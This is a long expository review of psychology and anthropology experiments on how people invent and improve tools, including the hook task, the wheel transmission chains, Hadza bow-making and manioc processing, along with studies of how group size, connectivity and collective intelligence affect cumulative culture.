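Familiarity with the materials may explain some differences of this kind. Lew-Levy and colleagues describe a child from a fishing and farming community in the Republic of the Congo who, when given the hook task, asked to go and get his fishing hook. He evidently knew that a hook would solve the problem. Outside an experiment, fetching one would have been more sensible than trying to make one from unfamiliar fuzzy wire.

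### How scoring changes the result

Rawlings, Flynn and Kendal (2026), in *It's not who you know*, gave the hook task to 256 children in English schools, and 210 of them (82 per cent) got the sticker out. This is a much higher success rate than in the earlier studies.

The children were aged 7 to 11, with an average age of 9.3. Many of those in the 2011 study were younger, and this study left out the ages at which nearly everyone fails. The children also had three minutes, and the researchers counted any method of getting the sticker. Sixty children dragged the bucket out without making a hook, and ten used other methods, such as shaping the pipe cleaner into a pincer. Only 140 children, 55 per cent of the total, bent the pipe cleaner into a hook.

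| Study | Ages | Time limit | Succeeded with a hook | Succeeded by any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues, 2016 (first study) | 5–7 | 1 minute | 48% | not reported |
| Frick and colleagues | 5–12 | 1 minute | 32% | not reported |
| Rawlings and colleagues | 7–11 | 3 minutes | 55% | 82% |

The 55 per cent is closer to the 2011 results, in which just over half of the eight-year-olds and 80 per cent of the ten-year-olds made a hook. It isn't evidence that children have become better at inventing hooks. It also isn't evidence that they have become worse, because a child who had already dragged the bucket out had no reason to make one. The extra time probably mattered less than the scoring, since successful children took an average of 45 seconds.

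Dragging the bucket out is also tool innovation, even though the child makes no new tool. Counting only hooks therefore underrates how well children solve the problem, but counting every method does not measure how well they make tools, which was the task's original purpose. Older children were more likely to make a hook than to drag the bucket, so the choice of score also affects how much invention seems to improve with age.

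Rawlings and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether friendships affect how much children invent or copy. Children whom many classmates named as friends were no more or less likely to solve the hook task. This is weak evidence that friends don't matter for invention, because each child worked alone, so no friend could suggest an idea.

### Adults and the usual purpose of an object

Adults usually find the hook task easy, but they struggle with some other problems. In one version of a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, people must fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and pin it to the wall as a shelf. People find this harder if the tacks are in the box at the start, because they see the box as a container. Psychologists call this functional fixedness, a difficulty in thinking of a new use for an object when its usual purpose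 is in mind.

Functional fixedness might result from growing up with objects that each have one special purpose, such as a corkscrew or a stapler. In *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture*, Tim German and Clark Barrett (2005) tested this idea with the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, who had few such objects. Participants, aged 16 on average, had to solve problems by using an object in an unusual way. Like people in industrial societies, they did worse if they had first seen the object serving its normal purpose. German and Barrett suggest that people everywhere may think of an artefact mainly in terms of what it was made for.

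This habit is usually helpful. A person who knows what a tool is for can benefit from its maker's ideas without working them out again, but may take longer to see what else the tool could do. Young children seem to have less difficulty with this. Lew-Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which five-year-olds did better than older children and adults at problems that called for unusual uses of objects or unusual ideas about causes.

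Yet five-year-olds are among the worst at the hook task, so an open mind about what objects are for is evidently not enough to invent a tool. The child also has to imagine a shape the material doesn't yet have and work out how to make it, which may take years of experience with objects. That experience may make adults quicker to think of bending a pipe cleaner into a hook, even though it makes them slower to think of using a box as a shelf.

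### Adults who reinvented stone-flaking

The hook task uses a modern material and a made-up problem, but researchers have also asked whether people can rediscover a real ancient technology. The earliest stone toolmakers struck stones to break off sharp flakes. Many archaeologists have taken this technique as early evidence that our ancestors learned techniques from each other, partly because modern people in experiments had learned to make flakes from demonstrations or instruction.

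William Snyder, Jonathan Reeves and Claudio Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, pointed out that earlier experiments in which everyone received some teaching couldn't show that teaching was necessary. They gave adults suitable stone and a puzzle that required a cutting tool, then left each person to work alone without a demonstration. They used questionnaires afterwards to identify 25 participants who had not known the techniques. These participants worked out early flaking methods for themselves, and made and used both flakes and the larger stones they came from.

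This is good evidence that basic stone-flaking lies within the zone of latent solutions of modern humans. The four captive chimpanzees, by contrast, never learned to make sharp flakes despite increasing help. However, the human participants had grown up with knives and broken glass, and probably knew that people once made tools from stone. Although they did not know how to flake a stone, they had a good idea of what a sharp edge could do, which an early toolmaker might have had to discover as well.

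The experiment shows that flaking alone doesn't prove our distant ancestors copied the technique, but it can't show that they invented it individually. The result also doesn't apply to the much more complex methods of the last 600,000 years. Success at making simple flakes in an afternoon is little evidence of what one person could achieve with those methods, even in a lifetime.

### From a few minutes to a lifetime

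A child who fails the hook task has had only one to three minutes to think of one idea. Lew-Levy and colleagues point out that such a child may know everything needed but be unable to recall it quickly enough. But a little more time may not help much. In a study that Cutting describes, children attempted the task three times in quick succession, and their success was stable across the attempts. No one has tested how many children would eventually make a hook if they had the tube and pipe cleaner for much longer, such as a month.

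Children outside the laboratory may have years to learn to make a tool, and a one-minute test would miss nearly all of that learning. Among the Gidra of New Guinea, parents give their children well-made small bows and expect them to work out how to make one without direct help. The children begin to make bows skilfully at around 14. They have a finished bow to examine, but they have to discover much of the method themselves.

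A group can acquire a tool even if few of its members would invent it alone. Suppose that only one child in ten would think of a hook, but the others could copy it. If 30 children worked separately, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. If a successful child then showed the others, nearly all of them would soon have hooks. Most would have copied a tool that began as one child's inference, so we can't tell from the hook task whether inference or copying matters more.

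The hook task also tests only one kind of invention. In *Eureka!*, Carr, Kendal and Flynn (2016) distinguish independent invention, in which a person comes up with a solution mainly by themselves, from modification, in which they change something they learned from others. They argue that children may find the two difficult for different reasons. The hook task measures independent invention, since the child starts with a straight pipe cleaner and has no working tool to improve. But Boyd and colleagues think bows and kayaks developed mainly through modification, so a child's failure at the hook task is weak evidence about how well people could have improved those tools.

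A success should be interpreted just as carefully, because the experimenter chose the problem and put a suitable material next to the tube. Jens Reimer, by contrast, had to decide for himself what might keep a kayak straight, and nobody had set out the material for him.

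## Experiments on whether tools can improve without anyone understanding them

Bows and kayaks probably developed through many changes to designs that already worked. Psychologists study this kind of improvement with transmission chains, in which each participant stands for a generation. The first participant makes something or solves a problem, and the experimenter gives the result to a second, who tries to do better before passing it to a third. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, describes chains in which people made paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets.

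Experimenters can use a chain of makers to test the cultural niche claim that tools can improve without anyone knowing why they work. Unlike archaeologists, who may find the improved tools but can't question their makers, experimenters can question everyone in the chain.

### A wheel on a slope

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in which French university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. Each of the wheel's four spokes carried a weight that could sit at any of 12 distances from the axle, which made 20,736 wheels possible. A student chose the four positions on a computer, an experimenter set the weights and released the wheel, and the student saw its speed.

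A wheel is easier to spin when its weights are close to the axle, for the same reason that skaters spin faster with their arms pulled in. It also starts better when it is heavier at the top and on the downhill side, because it then tips forward. But moving weights outwards to improve the start makes the wheel harder to spin, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between the two effects.

Derex and colleagues ran 14 chains of five students. Each student had five attempts, and everyone except the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Students earned more if their own wheels and the next student's were fast. By their last attempt, the first students' wheels averaged about 124 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds to cover the metre. The fifth students' wheels reached about 146, or 25 seconds. This closed more than 70 per cent of the gap between the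 first students' average and the fastest possible speed, about 154 metres per hour.

After the five attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. The first students got an average of 4.6 right and the fifth students 4.5. Random guessing among the three answers would average 3.3. So the students understood something about the wheel, but those who inherited fast wheels understood it no better than those who had started with nothing.

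### When students passed on their theories

Derex and colleagues ran another 14 chains in which students also wrote a short theory for the next person by completing the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". The wheels improved at about the same rate as before, and understanding barely changed. The last students in these chains did slightly better on the test than those in the chains without theories.

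Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about keeping the weights close to the axle, 17 got one about making the wheel heavier at the top and downhill side, 6 got one that covered both, and 18 got one that covered neither.

A theory about one factor helped students understand that factor but made them worse at judging the other. Students who had read that the weights should be near the center mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced wheel could do. Some students without a theory also happened to try only balanced wheels, and their understanding was uneven in the same way. This suggests that the theories did harm mainly by narrowing what students tried.

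These chains are weak evidence about what a good explanation would do, since hardly anyone received one. A craft teacher who knows why a bow breaks can tell a pupil more than a student participant can after five attempts at an unfamiliar wheel. To find out how much such teaching helps, researchers would have to give some chains a correct theory at the start.

### What the wheel experiment can support

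Derex and colleagues call the wheel a conservative test because it is much simpler than a bow. If students can't work out the wheel's two factors, nobody is likely to work out all the factors that matter in a bow. This is a good argument about understanding, but a simple tool is also easier to improve by trial and error, so the wheel may exaggerate how far people could improve a bow without understanding it.

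The experiment also did not include people who made all 25 attempts alone. The chains improved on what one student achieved in five attempts, but one student with 25 attempts might have done just as well. The results therefore support the claim that a tool can improve faster than people's understanding of it, but they don't show whether one person could have designed these wheels alone.

The students also did not choose at random. They tended to put the extra weight at the top and downhill side, where it helps, and Derex and colleagues say this ability to narrow the search certainly made improvement faster. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, made the same point to Scientific American for *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, arguing that imperfect understanding is still understanding and that the results don't necessarily contradict the cognitive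 niche view. Wentworth's objection to blind search therefore holds even here, because the students had a sense of which wheels were worth trying and passed their results along the chain.

### The case for technical reasoning

In *The elephant in the room*, the psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud (2020) complain that most explanations of how technology improves appeal to social abilities, such as teaching, imitation and understanding other minds. They think the most neglected factor is technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and how they act on each other. This reasoning need not involve words. A person who feels that a branch is too dry to bend is using it, even if they couldn't explain what drying does to wood.

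Osiurak and Reynaud were writing that article when the wheel experiment appeared, and its result seemed to contradict them. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how the Lyon team came to suspect the test of understanding. One of the three possible answers, "No difference", was never correct. A student who assumed that all three were equally common might have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those points, however well they understood the wheel.

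This could explain why the scores were low, but it doesn't fully explain why they stayed flat. The first and fifth students faced the same ten questions, so the extra option should have lowered their scores by about the same amount. It could have hidden part of an increase, but probably not a large one. The option also helps to identify people who misunderstand the wheel. Without it, someone who thinks that moving a weight makes no difference would have to guess between the two wheels, and would be right half the time.

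The study's small size is a better reason for caution. Understanding could plausibly have changed by anything from a loss of 0.34 points per generation to a gain of 0.25. A gain of 0.25 would add a whole point, out of ten, over the four steps from the first student to the fifth.

The Lyon team built its own wheel and repeated the experiment in February 2020. It wrote two new 24-question tests, with four possible answers per question and without a "no difference" option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, participants' understanding improved along with the wheels.

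People may learn how a wheel behaves by rolling good ones, so the rise doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. According to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024), the Lyon team also found that people who worked with the wheel without inheriting anything came to understand it better, while those who never worked with it understood it less well.

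*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment in which each participant received only partial or degraded information from the previous one. The system still improved over generations, and so did participants' understanding of it, which would be surprising if improvement depended on faithful copying. Osiurak and colleagues think that people use technical reasoning to reconstruct the missing information, and so arrive at similar good solutions. This evidence is more persuasive than the rise in test scores because participants had to fill in what they weren't given, although they could have done some of that by trial and error.

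The review of chain experiments still supports Derex's position on the main question, concluding that improvement can happen without accurate causal understanding as long as people selectively copy successful solutions. Both conclusions can be true, because causal understanding may produce most improvements in practice even if it isn't strictly necessary. The two sides also mean different things by understanding. Derex and colleagues tested whether students could predict which wheel would be faster, whereas Osiurak and Reynaud would count as understanding the unspoken hunch that led a student to put the weight on the downhill side.

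### A third team tries the wheel

Högberg and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people from the university, in 18 chains of five. Six chains followed the Lille procedure with written theories. In another six, the experimenter twice asked participants to explain their reasoning aloud. In the last six, participants passed on their two fastest wheels instead of their last two. Neither change made a clear difference, although six chains are too few to detect a small effect.

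| | Lille (Derex and colleagues) | Lyon (Osiurak and colleagues) | Gothenburg (Högberg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest possible wheel (metres per hour) | 154 | 230 | 210 |
| Test of understanding | 10 pairs of wheels | two tests of 24 questions | 10 pairs of wheels |
| "No difference" offered | yes | no | no |
| Wheels improved | yes | yes | yes |
| Test scores rose | no | yes | slightly |

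The Gothenburg team also graded the written theories from 0 to 4 for how much correct information they contained. The grades rose over the first four generations, and people who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels. The results were about 26 times as likely if theory quality and wheel speed were related as if they weren't. But scores on the ten pairs were unrelated to wheel speed or theory quality. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because people practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

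That criticism is reasonable, but the theories may not be a better measure. Every participant after the first had read the previous person's theory and could repeat the good parts. If each person copied the paragraph and improved it slightly, grades would rise even if no one understood the wheel better than the person before. The pairs of wheels at least required people to apply what they knew.

Högberg and colleagues have broader doubts about the task. A bow-maker spends years handling wood, but participants moved sliders on a screen, and many didn't at first notice the real wheel in front of them. They could choose among positions for the weights but couldn't add a spoke or change the axle, so the experiment can't test invention. All had been to school and knew some physics, although in Lille students with a background in physics or engineering scored no better on the test. Högberg and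 colleagues conclude that the experiment can't show how bows evolved, and that social learning and causal reasoning probably evolved together.

### What Hadza bow-makers know

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied this question among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who make the bows they depend on for hunting. More than 95 per cent of Hadza men own a bow. The bows are about as efficient as a modern recurve bow. At an archery competition with ten Hadza men, researchers found that about 70 per cent of the energy stored in a drawn bow went into the arrow.

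According to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow, such as making it harder to draw or increasing the distance between the string and the inside of the bow, would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the shot. They then compared the answers with what engineering and experiments show.

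The bow-makers understood only some of the trade-offs. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than aim for the best performance. Older men did not know significantly more than younger ones. No small group of experts stood out either, which is evidence against the explanation that a few people understand the bow and everyone else copies them.

The result for age also suggests that the missing knowledge is hard to pick up from experience. Hadza boys begin imitating their elders' bow-making as early as three, so a man of 60 has had more than 50 years to notice what affects an arrow. A hunter may seldom get the chance to learn this, because he would have to change one feature of a bow while keeping the rest the same.

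Boyd, who also worked on the wheel experiment, takes the interviews as evidence that complex technology can evolve with only partial causal understanding. Harris is more cautious. He says that the interviewees were more likely to have causal knowledge of some features of the bow than of others, and that the cognitive and cultural explanations shouldn't be treated as mutually exclusive.

As with the Fijian food taboos, the interviews are better evidence of how a design lasts than of how it began. They also miss what a craftsman knows by feel. He may thin a bow limb in the right place because it feels stiff there, yet answer a question about stiffness incorrectly.

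*An empirical comparison of knowledge and skill*, a study of the Tsimane' of Bolivia, suggests that this last problem is real. It compared what 43 people said about how to make an arrow or a bag with how well they made one, and found no association. The study acknowledges that with so few people it could have missed a moderate one. Still, the result gives researchers reason not to assume that the people who best explain how to make an arrow also make the best arrows.

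### Manioc and the danger of a shortcut

The treatment that removes cyanide from manioc is the standard example of a procedure that works for reasons its users can't state. In a passage reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, Henrich asks readers to imagine a mother in the Colombian Amazon who decides to find out which steps are necessary. She finds that a much shorter process removes the bitter taste. She saves hours of work, and her family seems well. Years or decades later, they develop chronic cyanide poisoning.

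The mother reasoned sensibly from the evidence she had. Henrich concludes that in such cases people do better to trust the inherited procedure than to rely on individual learning. He calls the steps "causally opaque", meaning a person can't easily work out what each one is for.

In the LessWrong post *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, DirectedEvolution objects that people can easily tell when manioc is dangerous. Victims of one recent outbreak became dizzy and vomited four to six hours after eating, so careful observers could have connected the illness to the meal and experimented until it stopped. This plausibly explains how people discovered that manioc needs treatment, but it doesn't address Henrich's case, in which the shortcut removes enough poison to prevent immediate illness but leaves enough to cause illness that develops slowly.

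Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin raise a different objection in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*. Henrich assumes that people who perform the extra steps must be copying on faith, since they can't notice any benefit from the work. Mercier and Morin suggest that fully processed manioc may taste better. Wilson and Dufour (2017) provide some support in *Toxic Varieties of Manioc in Amazonia*, which examines why the Tukanoan people prefer to grow the more poisonous kinds. Those kinds yield more, and the food itself mattered most to women choosing a variety. People who care that much about the food might well notice a skipped step.

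If Mercier and Morin are right, manioc is poor evidence for blind copying. It would still be good evidence that a procedure can protect people who don't know what it protects them from, because a cook who washes the pulp for its flavour also removes the cyanide. Researchers could test their suggestion by asking Tukanoan cooks to taste manioc prepared with and without the later steps.

The mother in Henrich's example is also imaginary. She illustrates why a shortcut would be dangerous, but she isn't evidence of how often people try one or what they conclude. The wheel experiment can't explain how the safe procedure arose, because a student saw each wheel's speed within a minute and could keep the faster one. People who shorten the treatment of manioc have no such measurement. They can copy what works only if they can see over many years which families stay healthy, or if something quicker,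 such as taste, happens to favor the safe procedure.

### How much understanding improvement needs

Whether tools can improve without anyone understanding them depends mostly on how soon a maker can see the result of a change. An archer can compare two bows in an afternoon by seeing how far they shoot. When results come quickly and each small change leaves a working tool, as with the wheel, people can get close to the best design by having a rough idea of what to try and keeping whatever works better, without knowing why. When the harm is slow or hidden, a person who understood the cause would have a large advantage, but the cause is also hardest to discover in those cases.

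Understanding matters more when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that someone who copies a technique without knowing the reasons for it can manage while the situation stays the same, but will struggle if the usual materials run out. A bow-maker who had to switch from yew to driftwood could not succeed by repeating the old steps, but would have a better chance if they knew why bows break. None of the wheel experiments tested this, because every participant received the same wheel, track and goal.

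Individual reasoning can contribute more when a tool is simple. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, had people make baskets and concluded that causal reasoning helped beginners plan a basket and helped people working alone refine their designs. They add that someone who found a discarded tool with scraps of food on it might work out how it was made and used. This becomes less likely the harder it is to tell from the finished object how it was made. The earliest tools were probably simple enough to work out this way, but a sinew-backed bow or a safe way to prepare manioc probably isn't.

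Understanding may still contribute a lot to a complicated tool if different people understand different parts of it. In Lille, 32 of the 56 inherited theories were right about one factor and left out the other. Together, these partial theories contained nearly everything a student needed to know. But each student in a chain heard from only one predecessor, so nobody could combine the two halves by comparing different people's findings.

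## Experiments on groups: size, connections and a collective intelligence factor

Each student in the wheel experiment heard from only one predecessor, but a young bow-maker can usually watch several people. Henrich's model predicts that a skill lasts longer and improves faster when more people learn from one another. Psychologists have tested this by varying group size or the number of people each learner can copy.

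### Do larger groups keep and improve more skills?

Maxime Derex and three colleagues published one of the best-known tests in *Nature* in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they recruited 366 male students to play a 15-round computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players first watched demonstrations of how to make a simple tool, an arrowhead, and a complex one, a fishing net. Nets earned more but were harder to make. Each player then worked alone, saw the others' scores, and could study the steps another player had used to make a tool before trying again.

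According to Derex's own summary, reprinted in The Dragon's Tales' *Experimental Evidence Supporting Larger Groups Required for More Complex Societies* (2013), players in larger groups lost less of what the demonstrations had taught and improved the designs more often, and their groups were more likely to keep making both tools. But Andersson and Read reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that analyses of groups and of individuals provide different information, and that one can't infer either result from the other.

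A made-up example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose each player in a group of two has a 20 per cent chance of still making good nets at the end. The chance that at least one of them can do it is 36 per cent. If each player in a group of 16 has only a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one can do it is 81 per cent. The larger group is more likely to keep the skill even though its average member is less likely to have it.

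The group result matters more for the survival of a craft, because one remaining expert can teach everyone else. Larger populations gain the same way in Henrich's model. But a group of 16 would have this advantage even if its members never looked at each other's work, so a higher group score alone is weak evidence that they learned more from each other.

*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing individual learners. Participants could learn from either one or five people in the previous laboratory generation. In the first experiment, beginners learned to use an image-editing program. Over ten generations, those with five people to learn from became steadily more skilled, while those with one did not improve. The second experiment began with experts trained to tie complicated knots. Skill declined over the generations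 in both conditions, but more slowly among those who had five people to learn from. In the last generation of each experiment, everyone who had learned from five people did better than those who had learned from one. This is stronger evidence that access to more people helps, although living in a large population doesn't guarantee such access.

In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) also found an advantage for larger groups. They had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles in chains, with either one or three people per generation. The chains with three people per generation accumulated more of the solution.

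A later experiment with paper planes found the opposite. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants could learn from one, two or four earlier planemakers. Participants who saw more planes had better ones to copy, but their own planes did not fly farther over the generations. Planes improved only when each participant learned from a single planemaker, and then by about as much as those of people who practised alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that seeing more planes had overloaded participants' memories, which made it harder to copy selectively.

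These results are compatible if having more people to copy helps only when learners can tell whom to copy and have time to study what that person did. A knot-tier who watches five experts may quickly see which of them ties the knot properly. Someone who looks at four folded planes has to remember a set of folds for each, and may combine features that don't work together.

### Comparing a group with one person

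A group may also do better than an individual simply because it puts in more work. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, used a game in which players combined basic materials to discover tools, then used the tools to make virtual totem poles. They compared people with simple computer programs and found that human reasoning contributed a great deal to the discoveries. Groups also made more complex totems than any isolated person did in the same time, but six people who each play for an hour spend a total of six hours on the problem.

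In 2024 Derex and three colleagues used the totem game to compare individuals and groups with equal total working time. Their experiment, reported in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, had 570 participants. Some played alone for four sessions of 25 minutes on separate days. Others formed chains of four, each playing for 25 minutes and inheriting the previous player's list of discoveries. A third set played for 25 minutes in groups of two or four and could look at each other's lists throughout.

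After 100 minutes of total work, the people who had played alone for four sessions clearly outscored both the chains and the groups of four, in large part because they had more practice. The inherited list explained how to make each tool, but players still had to remake the tools before using them. After three sessions, this took someone working alone about 3.2 minutes and a person at the same point in a chain 8.7 minutes. Members of a group also repeated each other's work. In groups of four, only 34 per cent of the combinations a player tried were new to the group, compared with 45 per cent in pairs.

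Derex and his colleagues don't accept that equal total time makes the comparison fair, because it gives the individual far more experience than any member of the chain. They also point out that working together gets around the limits of one person's time. No individual could put in the hours that went into a bow developed over twenty generations. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every group victory in the laboratory as evidence that groups think better, since one practised person may do more with the same amount of labour.

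The timing of the work also mattered. People who played alone for 50 minutes without a break did no better than pairs with the same total time. They tried about 210 combinations in the first half of the session but only 176 in the second. People who returned on another day did not slow down in this way and scored higher. Estimates of what an individual can achieve therefore depend on whether the person works in one long session or several short ones.

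### Why some separation can help

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested whether access to more people always helps, which would mean that groups do best when everyone can see everything. They put 144 students in 24 groups of six and gave each student 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time.

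The students started with six ingredients, which allowed 56 combinations. Two of these produced a new ingredient, either A1 or B1. A player who found A1 could use it to reach A2 and then A3, and each step earned a higher score. B1 led to B2 and B3 in the same way. To go further, a player had to combine A3 with B3, so a group that had explored only one path would get stuck.

In half of the groups, all six players saw each other's results after every attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts each player saw only their partner's results. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three attempts and then returned to their own pair. The table shows how many groups discovered each ingredient.

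| Discovery | Fully connected groups (of 12) | Partly connected groups (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 | 11 |
| B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Both A3 and B3 | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients then combined them. If the two arrangements were equally good, a split as uneven as seven to none would occur by chance about once in 200 experiments.

The fully connected groups failed because their members copied success too readily. When someone found a useful new ingredient, the others adopted it within two attempts in almost 70 per cent of cases. This was sensible for each player, since anyone who went back to look for the other path would have scored lower for a while. But once all six had A1, nobody was developing B1. These groups were ahead at first, but on average they made their best remedy after 35 attempts and did not improve on it in the remaining 37.

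The pairs progressed more slowly, but some followed the A path while others followed B, so a visitor could bring the missing half. Derex and Boyd compare this with the wheelbarrow, which combines a lever with a wheel. If everyone in a society had copied the best lever, there might have been no wheel to combine it with. But separation did not guarantee such differences. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had chosen the same path. In the other two, pairs started on different paths but ended up on the same one after they met.

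Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress depended on combining the two paths. The experiment shows that separation can help with problems of this kind, but not how common they are. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had found in 2012 that well-connected groups did better at searching a map for its most rewarding point. Derex and Boyd explain the difference by noting that players in that game could jump to any point on the map, so one lucky guess could rescue a stuck group. In the remedy game, a player had to find B1 and B2 before reaching B3.

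Remedies were also very easy to learn, because players could click on an ingredient to see how to make it. In real life, a small isolated group may lose skills before a visitor arrives, as the Polar Inuit did. Derex and Boyd therefore expect an intermediate amount of contact to work best, enough to prevent losses but not enough to make everyone alike. A mathematical model in *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) supports this. The best amount must depend on how hard a skill is to learn and how quickly people make discoveries, so we can't infer it for any past society from the students' results.

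### How a population keeps a method that few people discover

Both the totem game and the remedy game gave players an exact recipe for each discovery. Many useful skills are harder to pass on because they are ways of thinking through a problem. Bill Thompson, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied such a skill in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022). Their 3,450 participants had to put a row of items into a hidden order by comparing them, preferably as few times as possible.

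An algorithm is a procedure that solves a problem step by step, and some sorting algorithms are much better than others. To sort six items, for example, a person could compare all six to find the first, then the remaining five to find the second, and so on. This always takes 15 comparisons. They could instead build up a sorted row, sliding each new item back past its neighbours and stopping as soon as it is in place. If the items start in a random order, this takes about 11 comparisons on average. The second method is more efficient but easier to misunderstand, because someone watching has to work out why the person sometimes stops early.

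Participants passed their solutions down through 12 generations in 20 populations, and several of them discovered sorting algorithms that computer scientists already knew. Complex algorithms tended to last in populations where participants could choose whom to learn from. Without this choice, they often died out, and people settled on simpler methods that were less efficient but easier to pass on.

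Letting learners choose their teachers can help a difficult method spread. Suppose that only half of the people who try to learn the method succeed. If learners get their teachers at random, each person who knows the method will teach one learner on average, so the number who know it will halve every generation and fall to about 3 per cent of the original after five generations. If learners can choose, a person with excellent results may attract three or four of them, and the method will then spread even though half of the learners fail.

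This result partly supports both sides of the dispute about human inventiveness. The best algorithms began with a few individuals who reasoned unusually well, which is consistent with the cognitive niche view, but those discoveries often disappeared without selective copying, which supports the cultural niche view. Learners could choose a teacher by results alone, as someone might copy the best bow-maker, but they then had to understand enough of the algorithm to use it themselves.

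Other people's results can also help someone reason. Derex and Boyd (2018), in *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, asked participants to infer a general rule from unfamiliar problems. Those who could see other people's answers needed more evidence before they inferred the rule, which suggests that they thought less hard. On difficult problems, however, they benefited from other people's lucky guesses, which gave them successful examples they might never have produced alone, so copying may eventually improve understanding even if it reduces it at first.

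### Do groups have a general intelligence of their own?

Henrich told the journalist Ed Yong (2013), in *United We Improve*, that for producing complex tools "it's better to be social than smart". The experiments on group size and connections can't test that comparison, because they varied how people were connected but not their ability. A separate line of research has measured both members' ability and how they work together. It began with a proposal that groups have a general ability, called c, the counterpart of g in individuals.

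Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues proposed a collective intelligence factor in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They tested 699 people in two studies, the first with 40 groups of three and the second with 152 groups of two to five. The groups worked together on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources.

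Researchers extract c in the same way as g, but with one score per group on each task instead of one per person. If groups that do well on one task also tend to do well on the others, a single factor will account for much of the variation in the scores. When every pair of k tasks has the same correlation r, the share of the variation that falls on the main factor is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With five tasks and correlations of 0.3, the first factor accounts for 44 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with 20 per cent if the tasks were unrelated. Woolley and colleagues found 43 per cent in their first study and 44 per cent in their second. They then estimated each group's c by combining its scores, giving more weight to the tasks most closely related to the rest.

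A group's c also predicted how well it did on a task that had not been used to calculate c. The correlation was 0.52 in the first study, where groups played draughts against a computer, and 0.28 in the second, where they worked on a building design problem. The next table shows how c was related to the groups' members and their behaviour.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 |
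| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Members' average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Uneven turn-taking in conversation | −0.41 |

In the test of social sensitivity, people judged what someone was thinking or feeling from a photograph of that person's eyes. Women scored higher on this test, which largely explained why groups with more women had a higher c. Turn-taking was recorded in only some of the groups. Among these, groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to do worse.

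These correlations are modest. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, and here it is about 2 per cent for average intelligence, 7 per cent for social sensitivity and 17 per cent for turn-taking. The turn-taking result also doesn't show that groups would improve if everyone spoke equally. People may talk less when they have no idea how to solve a problem, so struggling with a task could itself make a group's turn-taking uneven.

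Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, members' intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group performance. When Bates and Gupta used a statistical model to separate the general factor from effects specific to each task, individual intelligence explained all of the differences in that factor. They found no benefit from having more women or more even turn-taking. On this account, c mostly measures members' g.

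Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson raised a more basic doubt the same year, in a comment on Woolley's study. They re-examined published group data and judged the evidence for any general factor weak. Their simulations suggested that correlations between tasks could arise because some participants made little effort. A group that makes little effort will do badly at puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation alike, but its scores would reflect its motivation that day rather than a lasting ability.

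Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues responded to such doubts with a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). It combined 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and the results supported a single general factor that also predicted performance on other tasks. Members' skill contributed to this factor, but how the group worked together was a more important predictor.

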